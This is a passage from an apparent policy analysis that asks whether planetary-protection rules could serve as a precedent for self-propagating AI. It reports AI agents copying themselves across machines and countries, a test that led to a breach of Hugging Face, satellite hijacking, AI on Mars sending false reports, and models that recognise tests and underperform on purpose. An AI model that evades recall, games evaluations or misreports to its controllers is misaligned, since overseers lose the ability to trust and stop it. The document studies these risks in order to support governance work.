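Tracing the agent is harder if it pays with stolen accounts or moves between countries. The chain of copies in Palisade's test passed through four countries in under three hours, and police in each country could have seized only the machines there.

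Anyone who finds a copy can unplug the machine it runs on, but clearing a whole population is much harder because one surviving copy may be able to start spreading again. If defenders had a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they would find all of 100 copies only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and all of 1,000 copies about once in 23,000 attempts. Real copies would resemble one another, so a given search method might find nearly all of them or miss them all. Defenders could also protect machines they had not yet searched by repairing the weakness that let the agent in.

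Of the four places, this is the only one that already has both plenty of suitable hardware and models that anyone can run.

### What is in orbit and what is planned

A few small AI computers are already in space. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by an AI research organisation, describes Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite launched in 2025 with an Nvidia H100 GPU. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit.

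Companies are interested in putting data centers in orbit mainly because of the sunlight. A solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Operators also avoid waiting years for a grid connection. Google plans to test the idea with Project Suncatcher, and the European project ASCEND aims to have a working system from 2030.

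SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 30 January, it applied to the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites (FCC, 2026). The commission approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November. On 1 December, Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

The licence requires SpaceX to have only one satellite in place by November 2033, according to Canales (2026) in *Starmind*, so it does not mean that a million are coming soon. The company says its goal would take thousands of Starship rocket launches a year, but regulators have approved or cleared only about 145. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, which had asked the FCC to reject the application, but Forethought also uses the figure of 145.

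Forethought thinks data centres in orbit are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030. They could become competitive within three to five years if launch costs fall from about $1,500 per kilogram to $100. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2031, whereas forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres on the ground by 2030. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts is working in orbit by the end of 2030, but that would take more than 10,000 Starship launches in a year.

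Even a small share of the world's computing power could run many AI systems. If each GPU and its supporting equipment used 2 kilowatts, 4 gigawatts would power two million GPUs, and Qwen3.6-27B needs only one. Forethought expects slow connections between satellites to make orbit a poor place to train large models, at least at first. That would not stop a self-propagating AI from running there, because it only needs to run an already trained model.

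### Does orbit escape state control?

Vishal Sharma argues in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* that AI systems in orbit "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected". A court cannot seize a server 500 kilometres up, and a regulator cannot board it to audit it.

Satellites have owners on Earth. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object retains jurisdiction and control over it. An American court could therefore order SpaceX to switch off a satellite and punish the company if it refused. A government can also withhold the licences the company needs and close the launch sites and ground stations it depends on.

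Sharma's argument about other countries is stronger. No treaty obliges the United States to enforce Indian or European privacy law on an American satellite. But an Indian regulator has much the same problem with a server in Texas, so the difficulty is mostly one that foreign data centres already pose.

The law does have some gaps specific to space. In *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Vale (2026) notes that the jurisdiction rules in the recent UN Convention against Cybercrime cover ships and aircraft but not satellites. Some people want regulators to recognise a "digital flag state", so that data on a satellite would fall under the law of the country where the satellite is registered, much as a ship falls under the law of its flag. Vale also expects AI agents and assembly in orbit to complicate jurisdiction further. If an agent copied itself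 from an American satellite to a Chinese one, for example, the law governing its hardware would change in seconds.

American supervision is also divided among several agencies. In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) argues that these agencies coordinate too little to test companies' claims properly. None of the duties she describes includes checking what an AI system on a satellite is doing.

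Radar and telescopes can follow a satellite, but they can't show which program it is running. A government has to rely on the operator for that information. Sharma proposes building cryptographically protected monitoring software into the hardware so that regulators could verify compliance from the ground. Engineers would have to install any special hardware before launch, because nobody could add it later.

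### If the operator loses control

Licences and court orders work only while the operator can command its satellites. Forethought considers orbit a safer place than the ground to keep valuable model weights, because insiders and burglars can't reach the machines. The weak points are the control centres and ground stations. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by attacking the ground systems of a single satellite network. An attacker, or an agent acting alone, might take over many AI satellites in the same way. The registry lists owners, so it would not identify whoever had taken control.

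The operator could try to cut the satellites off. According to the FCC notice, Starmind will send its traffic by laser to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which will pass it to the ground. Closing one ground station might therefore only reroute the traffic through another. The FCC can restrict radio links in a licence, and it allows the satellite Earendil-1 to transmit only while in view of listed ground stations. A hijacker could ignore such a condition, so the network itself would have to block the traffic.

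An isolated satellite could keep running on sunlight, but it could do little to anyone on Earth, and its hardware would wear out. Forethought assumes that 9% of an orbital data centre's chips fail each year and that nobody can replace them, so about 38% have failed after five years. An AI population in orbit could copy itself only to satellites that people had already launched, so without new launches it would have less and less working hardware to run on.

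Destroying the satellites would be a last resort. Forethought describes them as unusually easy to observe and destroy, but each anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a satellite costs a few million to replace. Every hit would also leave debris that could damage other countries' spacecraft.

### The Moon and Mars

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. If something went wrong on Mars, the news could take 22 minutes to reach Earth, and an order to stop could take another 22 to get back. Roughly every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and controllers stop sending commands for about two weeks.

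The ordinary signal delay is short compared with how long people take to notice a problem. Palisade's agent took an average of 54 minutes to make each new copy, longer than the longest signal round trip to Mars. OpenAI took weeks to trace the Hugging Face attack to agents on its own computers. A 45-minute delay would matter mainly if controllers were watching closely and an agent could do serious damage within the hour.

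An AI system on Mars would be hard to observe. Controllers learn about a machine there mainly from what it transmits, and an AI system that controlled the radio could send false reports. An orbiter could photograph the machine, but the pictures would not reveal its software.

Article XII of the treaty requires states to let one another's representatives visit their stations and equipment on the Moon and other worlds, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. The right does not extend to satellites in Earth orbit. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* reports that nobody has yet made such an inspection, and that it is unclear what a state's duty of "continuing supervision" means for a long mission far from Earth. An inspector would take about seven months to reach Mars, which leaves enough time to delete or hide a program.

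For now, a self-propagating AI would have almost nothing to run on on the Moon or Mars. The computers on today's rovers are far too weak for a large language model, and every replacement part has to come from Earth. That would change if companies built bases with their own data centres. Sharma expects lunar settlements to depend on AI to control their oxygen, navigation and supplies. Controllers on Earth might then be unable to switch that AI off without endangering the crew.

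### Machines that build their own hardware

So far, people have had to supply every computer an AI system might use. A self-replicating probe would remove that limit by making its own. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do this. The machine needs a part that builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a part that copies the instructions, and a controller that runs the two in order. It first follows the instructions to build a new machine, then copies them, without interpreting them, into the new machine's memory. Because the machine copies the instructions, they don't have to contain a complete description of themselves, which would have to contain another description, and so on for ever.

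Later writers applied the idea to space travel. A probe would fly to another star, mine an asteroid for materials and build several copies of itself, which would leave for other stars and do the same. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any civilisation far ahead of ours would be able to build such probes, and that their descendants would reach every star in the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Since there are none here, he concluded that nobody has sent any and that humans are probably alone in the galaxy.

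Carl Sagan, who had helped calculate how fast a microbe might fill Mars, wrote a reply with William Newman in 1983. They thought no intelligent species would be reckless enough to release machines that multiplied without limit. If they were right, we could infer little from the absence of probes about whether other civilisations exist.

Sagan and Newman's explanation requires every capable civilisation, and every faction within it, to hold back for as long as the civilisation lasts, because a single exception could fill the galaxy with self-copying machines. Tipler's argument needs only one civilisation to build them, but the machines would also have to survive thousands of years between stars and keep copying themselves accurately. Nobody has built a machine that can do this, so the evidence can't settle the matter.

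Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, doubts that people will refuse to build such useful machines. He is developing one for the Moon, where it would use local materials to set up industry cheaply. His team has 3D-printed electric motors but has not yet printed working computing parts. A machine that depends on chips from Earth can multiply only while someone keeps sending them. Ellery has suggested withholding supplies like these as a kill switch, but this would not work on probes bound for other stars.

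### A counter that limits the generations

Ellery therefore proposes a limit inside the machine, modelled on telomeres. These are caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides, until the cell can no longer divide. The machine's memory would have a tail of blank cells, one for each permitted generation. In each generation, the machine would:

1. physically remove one cell from its own tail;
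2. use a second counter to limit itself to two offspring;
3. build the hardware for each, with the same shortened tail;
4. copy its instructions into the new memory.

Parents and offspring always have tails of the same length, so they all run out together. If each machine builds r offspring per generation, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i

With two offspring and 13 generations, this gives 3¹³, or about 1.6 million machines. Ellery also gives 424 billion for 24 generations, but his formula produces 282 billion. The larger number comes from adding up the population after every generation, which counts the surviving parents again each time.

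Ellery worries most about the second counter. If it fails, a machine can keep building offspring within a single generation, which he compares to cancer. Suppose the first machine had a fault that let it build ten offspring per generation instead of two, and passed the fault on. Even with the tail working perfectly, there would be 11¹³ machines, or about 35 trillion, after 13 generations.

A rare fault becomes likely once there are enough machines. If each of the 1.6 million machines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ignoring its counters, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one did. Its descendants could inherit the fault and soon outnumber the rest.

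Ellery suggests error-correcting codes to keep the instructions from changing, and a built-in virus as a final safeguard. If a machine started on a third offspring, the virus would scramble the machine's control system so that it could no longer reproduce. This could catch a fault in the second counter, but damage to the memory might disable the virus too. None of these safeguards would restrain a builder who left them out.

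The counter would be much weaker in software. Ellery wants the machine to remove a physical part because a number in memory is easier to alter. An AI system's generation count would be a number in memory, and anyone with an old backup could start again from the full allowance.

### What planetary protection leaves out

COSPAR's policy does not apply to computers on Earth or data centres in Earth orbit. For a self-replicating machine sent to another world, it covers only the organisms and organic material involved.

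Suppose a company sends a sterile mining robot to an asteroid of no interest for studying the origin of life, where it builds a thousand copies of itself from local metal. This is a Category I mission, so the company only has to provide basic documentation. Mars has stricter limits, but the robot would arrive with no spores, and copies made from Martian metal would add none. The rules would apply if its waste heat might melt buried ice and create a special region, or if it carried microbes there from a dirtier lander nearby, but they don't limit the number of machines.

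Other parts of space law help a little. If the robots might interfere with another country's mission, Article IX would require the responsible government to consult that country first. A 1978 convention bans hostile changes to the environment, including in space, but it would not cover an accident or a badly run business. Jurisdiction over the copies is also uncertain. The treaty bases jurisdiction on the registration of objects launched into space, and nobody would have launched a robot made on an asteroid. The owner of the first robot might own the rest, because the treaty protects the ownership of objects built on other worlds, but no court has considered such a case.

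COSPAR had no specific requirements for interstellar missions in 2023, according to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*. A spacecraft that left the solar system without passing close to a planet would probably have needed no protective measures, and this could have included a self-replicating probe.

Planetary protection also relies on checks before launch, which an AI system could bypass. Forethought suggests launching satellites with no model on board and sending the weights up later over an encrypted link, to prevent theft on the ground. An inspector at the launch site would then have no AI to examine.

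## Does the precedent hold? The argument premise by premise

Planetary protection doesn't cover software, but it could still be a useful precedent if the reasons behind it also apply to AI. Hardly anyone has published work on whether they do. *Space Exploration as Cognitive Security* (Strom, 2026) discusses both Article IX and dangerous AI, but it argues that exploring other worlds teaches people to value nature, and so to build AI that values it too. *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Begoli and Sadovnik, 2025) borrows instead from the search for alien intelligence and proposes strict standards for detecting human-level AI.

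### What a precedent can prove

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. None was similar enough to provide a complete model. Vermeer looked for the features that made each set of rules succeed or fail, such as the cost of entering the field and whether there were physical things to control, and asked whether AI shared them.

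The history of genetic engineering shows why this is necessary. In the 1970s, scientists who were worried about combining DNA from different organisms voluntarily paused certain experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Scientists later called for a similar pause on editing human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of edited babies anyway. By then the field had more participants and more money, and people disagreed about ethics as well as laboratory safety. Since the same approach failed the second time within one field, it could also fail in a different one.

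A precedent can show that a kind of rule is possible and help to identify the conditions it depended on. It can't show that the rule will work where those conditions are missing. Planetary protection shows that governments can accept limits on something that might multiply out of reach, before it has harmed anyone, and mostly keep to them for decades. To extend this to AI, someone would have to accept five premises:

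1. Microbes and self-propagating AI can both multiply after release.
2. Nobody can then watch or recall them.
3. There is a point before release where people can control them.
4. A measurement at that point can tell safe from unsafe.
5. The people who control that point will comply with the rules.

The first two premises explain why a rule would have to apply before release, and the other three explain why it could work. If AI can spread beyond recall but no one can measure whether a system is safe, the danger is real but planetary protection offers little help with it. If people can recall an AI system, a mistake before release matters much less.

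### Can both multiply after release?

The evidence that AI can multiply is stronger than the evidence that microbes can multiply on Mars. Nobody has seen an Earth microbe grow there, but Palisade's researchers watched a small open model copy itself to three machines in a row. The comparison between self-replicating probes and living things is an old one. According to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman objected to such probes partly because the probes were too much like viruses.

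Mars is cold, dry and full of radiation, while computers are built to run software. This difference makes it more plausible that AI could multiply, but it weakens the precedent, because the harsh Martian environment has always helped spacecraft engineers prevent contamination.

The invented lander used earlier to explain the probability of contamination shows how much a hostile environment lowers the risk. About 300 of its 300,000 spores survived the landing, and the estimate fell to 0.00003 only because very few of those would reach a habitable place and grow there. If every surviving spore could grow wherever it fell, the estimate would be 300. To meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, engineers would then have to cut the number of spores at launch three-million-fold, to an average of 0.1 per lander. No cleanroom has achieved that for a whole spacecraft. The rules for Mars are practical largely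 because conditions there kill most of the spores that engineers fail to remove.

An AI agent can also search for a suitable machine, try again after a failure or pay for a server, whereas a spore stays where the wind leaves it. The average computer may be a poor host, but the agent needs only some computers to be good ones.

However, most computers cannot run a capable language model, so a self-propagating AI has fewer places to spread than this suggests. People can also make it harder for the AI to spread. A server's owner can fix the vulnerability that let an agent in, and a hosting company can check who is renting its GPUs, whereas nobody can cool a damp patch on Mars to stop microbes from growing there.

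So the first premise holds for computers on Earth as a statement about what AI systems can do, but this doesn't show that a population of them would last. In orbit and on other worlds, AI can multiply only on hardware that people have supplied.

### Can nobody watch or recall them?

For microbes, this premise is close to certain. A bacterium in Martian soil sends no signal, and no mission could collect all its descendants. The rules for spacecraft therefore treat contamination as irreversible.

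People can often intervene after an AI system starts running. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record what its agents do, trace an action to an account, withdraw the account's access and shut the model down. If an agent runs on someone else's machine, the owner may notice it and unplug the machine.

Much of this depends on the developer keeping the weights private. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast AI with nuclear technology, where other countries can easily notice when reactors, fuel or scientists cross a border. They write that very little can prevent a model's spread once its developer publishes it. The developer can release a safer version, but users don't have to adopt it.

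Recall also has to be quick. Palisade's agent took about 54 minutes to make each new copy on easy targets. If every copy made another in that time and none failed, one copy would become about a thousand in nine hours. Real attempts would fail far more often. Even so, a log helps only if someone reads it in time, and OpenAI took weeks to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

The premise is therefore too broad for AI, because people can observe, trace and stop most systems today. It fits a population scattered over private computers, or a probe that has left the solar system, much better than it fits an agent on a developer's own servers or a satellite that its operator can still control.

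### Is there a point of control before release?

Reaching Mars requires a rocket launch, which is rare and highly visible. Copying model weights is neither rare nor visible. Alibaba's larger Qwen model is 119 gigabytes, so copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 16 minutes, and nobody nearby would see anything. Inspectors can watch a launch site, but they can't watch every computer that has a copy of the files.

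The better comparison for a launch is the first time the weights leave the developer's control. Until then, they exist only on machines that a known company owns or rents. Training a leading model is also expensive and requires large numbers of advanced chips, which few countries can make. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the computing power needed to build AI models. Like preparing a Mars mission, a large training run therefore takes planning, money and equipment that other people can count.

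Vermeer draws a similar lesson from nuclear weapons. Governments tried to keep bomb-making secret, but could never recover a secret once it leaked. They had more success with physical things such as nuclear fuel, test explosions and missiles. AI chips are the nearest equivalent.

#### The lesson from encryption

Vermeer's history of encryption is less encouraging. The US government tried to limit the spread of encryption software, but it could not stop people from sharing open-source programs, and free-speech protections made its legal position doubtful. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

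That advice applies fully to published models but less strongly to guarded ones. The people who wrote open-source encryption programs wanted everyone to have them, whereas a company that sells access to its model wants to keep the weights secret. The government would therefore be supporting the company's own precautions against theft, not suppressing something its makers were giving away.

Guarding a model provides control only for a time. In 2024, Klyman and Piliero found that anyone could download many models just one generation behind the leading ones. If that continues, a dangerous ability that appears first in a guarded model will later appear in a published one. COSPAR also protects Mars for a limited period, but it chose the 50 years itself, whereas a competitor can end an AI developer's control by publishing a similar model. Vermeer adds that controlling physical equipment may stop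 working altogether if people learn to build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

#### When the test is the release

A lander cannot contaminate Mars while it is in a cleanroom, but an AI model has to run before anyone can test it, and a realistic test may give it tools, permissions and a connection to other computers. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a cybersecurity test, so the company's controls failed while it was still measuring what the agents could do.

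Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens are a better guide here than spacecraft cleanrooms because their staff, like AI developers, work with something that could escape while they study it. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments consider requiring companies to assess the risks of advanced AI systems in secure facilities before putting them on the market. Controls would then have to be in place before the first test in which an agent could reach an outside network, which may be months before the public sees the model.

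The third premise holds for guarded models if control begins that early. It also holds for computers and robots sent into space, since somebody has to launch them. It fails for weights that are already public.

### Can a measurement tell safe from unsafe?

COSPAR's rules have been useful even though their measurements were imperfect from the start, so the first tests for self-propagating AI would not have to be perfect either. According to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017), COSPAR's 1964 limits were only an interim framework. Three years later, COSPAR replaced them with limits on the chance of contaminating a planet during the period of biological exploration. The later spore count also has large gaps.

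Technicians who swab a spacecraft for microbes can sample only part of it. AI researchers have an advantage here because every copy of a model's weights is identical, so they can test one copy thousands of times and restore it to its original state after each test. But they can't draw conclusions about every agent built on those weights, because an agent's abilities also depend on its tools, its permissions and how many other agents it works with.

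#### A model can react to the test

A model's behaviour can depend on what it has learned about its situation, as it did in the experiment with Claude 3 Opus, whereas a spore grows at the same rate whether or not someone is counting colonies. A model that could recognise a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, or deliberately do badly at a task that would reveal a dangerous ability.

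This changes what researchers gain by repeating a test. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and each test catches a dangerous model nine times out of ten.

| Chance that a model is dangerous | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Each test is independent | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Half of dangerous models recognise every test and pass | 5.8% | 5.3% |

Three passes would be very reassuring if the tests were independent. But if half of the dangerous models can recognise a test, more tests of the same kind add almost no reassurance, because the models that passed the first one will pass the others too. The numbers are invented, but the problem would arise with any share of models that always recognised the test.

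Researchers can reduce the problem by training a model to do its best at the task, disguising the test or examining the model's internal workings. They can also rely more on positive results than on negative ones. A model that copies itself to another machine has shown that it can do so under those conditions, whereas a model that fails may have lacked the ability, the right tools or the inclination.

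To meet the strictest limits, spacecraft builders rely on heat that kills a known share of the spores, rather than on a test that finds none afterwards. AI developers have no treatment with a similarly known effect. Killing spores is also permanent, whereas training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not be. Klyman and Piliero point out that other people can cheaply remove such restrictions with further training.

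#### The abilities are the purpose

A Mars rover drives and drills just as well without microbes, provided that the heat used to sterilize it doesn't damage its parts. But an AI agent is useful because it can install software, rent a server and correct its own mistakes. Those same abilities would help it spread, and a developer that removed them all would have little left to sell.

Klyman and Piliero see the same difficulty with other dangers from AI. A nuclear power station can produce electricity without making material suitable for a bomb, so inspectors can check that it isn't making any. A model that helps chemists design medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent, and there is no similar dividing line between the two uses.

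AI models can learn rules through training and follow them, as astronauts can, though both may break them. In this respect AI is more like a crew member than a microbe carried on a spacecraft. The guidelines for crews are the least developed part of planetary protection policy, so the precedent offers the least detail on the case that AI most resembles.

Pioneer Labs proposes to show only that its engineered microbes could not multiply on Mars, so they could still be useful. Similarly, a developer might leave an agent's abilities intact but restrict its access to weights, money and computing power, then test whether the restrictions hold. This would be easier than proving what the model would do without them, but the result would apply only to agents that run under those restrictions.

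The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Measurement can show that some systems are unsafe and can support a claim about a particular agent with particular permissions, but no existing test can certify that a capable set of weights will be safe wherever someone runs it.

### Will the people in control comply?

Space agencies complied with a voluntary policy partly because they wanted clean data for their own research. AI companies have similar reasons to prevent some kinds of escape. Stolen weights would help their competitors, and an agent that broke into a customer's computers would be bad for business. But a company that publishes its weights no longer has to worry about their theft, and any company may decide that a precaution costs more than the damage the company itself would suffer without it.

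Klyman and Piliero offer another reason for hope. They recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI because it holds countries responsible for what their companies do, which gives governments a motive to supervise those companies. This principle would be valuable for AI, but it would need a new agreement. Even in space, the treaty has not yet led the United States to name a regulator for its companies' missions beyond Earth orbit.

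AI also involves far more companies than early space exploration did. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. When COSPAR set its first limits, only the United States and the Soviet Union were sending spacecraft to the planets, and neither did so for profit.

#### Commercial rivalry

A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its public safety commitments in February 2026. The company would no longer promise to delay research it considered potentially dangerous if it believed it had no significant lead over a competitor. The commitments were never binding, so nobody had to approve the change.

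In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the statement called on the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. A voluntary standard like COSPAR's is unlikely to be enough when people at the companies where control would have to be applied say they can't easily stop alone.

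Vermeer reached a similar conclusion about pauses. A 2023 open letter called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI models, but developers, including many of its signatories, promptly ignored it. Vermeer thought a pause had little chance unless people first agreed on the risk, though an incident that made the danger obvious might change this. The Hugging Face incident has since made one danger more concrete, but it did limited harm.

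#### The antitrust suit

Companies could escape this pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law may stop them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for industry-wide cooperation to slow AI development and improve safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users.

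The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly would make subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. According to Huamani, they object to competitors replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, and their lead lawyer argues that private agreements would make AI more dangerous. They don't object to a company slowing down alone.

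Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Officials have been suspicious of AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a much broader antitrust exemption, which would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning using the rules to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust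 Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

A court has not yet decided whether there was an illegal agreement. Antitrust specialists also disagree about how much protection safety work needs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them, and most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. Several suggested that companies describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

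Another specialist doubted that a court could weigh safety against reduced competition at all. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. On that view, good intentions would not make an agreement to slow down legal.

The law probably leaves more room for shared tests than for a shared timetable. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more joint safety work under existing law than the debate over a waiver suggests. One of the Chamber's specialists thought a standard-setting organisation might work without a change in the law. Such an organisation could define a test for self-replication and leave each company to decide how fast to develop its models. The plaintiffs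 would have a stronger argument if competitors also agreed to hold back every model that failed the test.

A government could avoid much of the problem by making the test compulsory, since companies would then be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. Space agencies did not need this protection, because they were not selling competing products when they helped write COSPAR's policy. For AI, the fifth premise is doubtful while compliance is voluntary. It becomes more plausible if the governments with the most computing power require the same precautions from all their developers, so that no developer loses customers by taking them.

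### Where the argument holds

The problems with measurement and compliance affect every place where an AI system might run, but the other three premises depend on the place.

| Place | Can AI multiply there? | Would it be past recall? | Is there a point of control first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or hijacked computers, guarded model | Yes, if its weights get out | Perhaps, once copies are scattered | Yes, while the developer guards the weights |
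| Private or hijacked computers, published model | Yes | Perhaps, once copies are scattered | Not if the weights are already public |
| Earth orbit | Only on satellites that people have launched | Only if the operator loses control | Yes, at launch and when the operator sends up new weights |
| The Moon and Mars | Not yet, for lack of hardware | Only if the machine stops obeying | Yes, before launch and before each upload |
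| Self-replicating probes | Yes, if anyone learns to build them | Yes, once they leave the solar system | Yes, before launch |

Self-replicating probes fit the first three premises best. They would multiply without further help, and their builders would have one clear opportunity to control them. Measurement would be harder than for any microbe because the probes would be designed to copy themselves. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a probe would need a capable AI to function, but its makers would have to constrain that AI to prevent harm. A test before launch would need to show that those constraints would still work in descendants built thousands of years later.

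The precedent is useful in orbit and on other worlds mainly as a precaution. Hardware still has to come from Earth, and a government can refuse a launch or a radio licence whether or not AI companies are competing. Regulators therefore have time to write rules before an AI system would have much computing power to use there. The rules would have to cover uploads as well as launches.

Guarded models on Earth are the most important case in which the argument still works. The developer controls the weights, the danger is close enough to matter, and a government could act before the first risky test. The argument depends on how good the test is and whether the company is willing to obey the result, and these are its two weakest premises.

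Rules modeled on planetary protection would come too late for models that anyone can already download. The zebra mussel in the Great Lakes is a closer match. Inspecting ships can prevent the next invasion, but it does nothing about the mussels already there, which people have to deal with in each lake and pipe.

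## Which planetary protection rules could be adapted for AI

Several documents already deal with AI systems that copy themselves. Those that would forbid self-copying have no legal force, and the only one backed by law lets each developer propose how much risk is acceptable.

### Existing rules on replication

The clearest ban comes from scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement came from a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed it, according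 to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

This wording covers what a system can do, even if it never does it. Qwen3.6-27B therefore already exceeds the statement's limit, because it copied itself without help in Palisade's test after someone told it to start. The statement is not binding, so the model's publisher broke no rule.

IDAIS also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. A country would need to pass an international audit of its rules to keep access to global markets.

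In September 2025, the non-profits CeSIA and The Future Society launched a wider campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers' examples of red lines include a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", but the organisers do not endorse any particular red line. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Union was still trying to win support for a global pact in late November 2026, so governments will probably miss the deadline.

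The EU has the strongest law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Developers who sign must examine four kinds of risk for every model the code covers. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists self-replication as a possible cause.

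The code does not ban self-replication or set a limit for it. Each developer defines its own risk levels, explains which it would accept and describes the safeguards for each. The equivalent in planetary protection would be letting each mission team set its own spore limit and then checking whether the team had justified it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards. Uuk summarises an open letter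 from campaigners and researchers who complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

Developers' own safety policies give less attention to replication. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" only as a research category, so the company is still working out how it could cause harm and how to measure it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law.

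Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary. Its thresholds include help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems and the automation of research, but none of these limits replication itself. The policy recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model will not cause the harm in question. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all of its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The first version of the policy promised a pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

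A company that writes its own rule can rewrite it, and Anthropic brought five versions of its rule into effect between February and July 2026. COSPAR's policy changes too, but a mission team cannot change it. A company can also fail to apply its own rule. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability before the company has specified suitable safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, experts said that the models involved may already have crossed one of OpenAI's red lines (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

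### Proposals from late 2026

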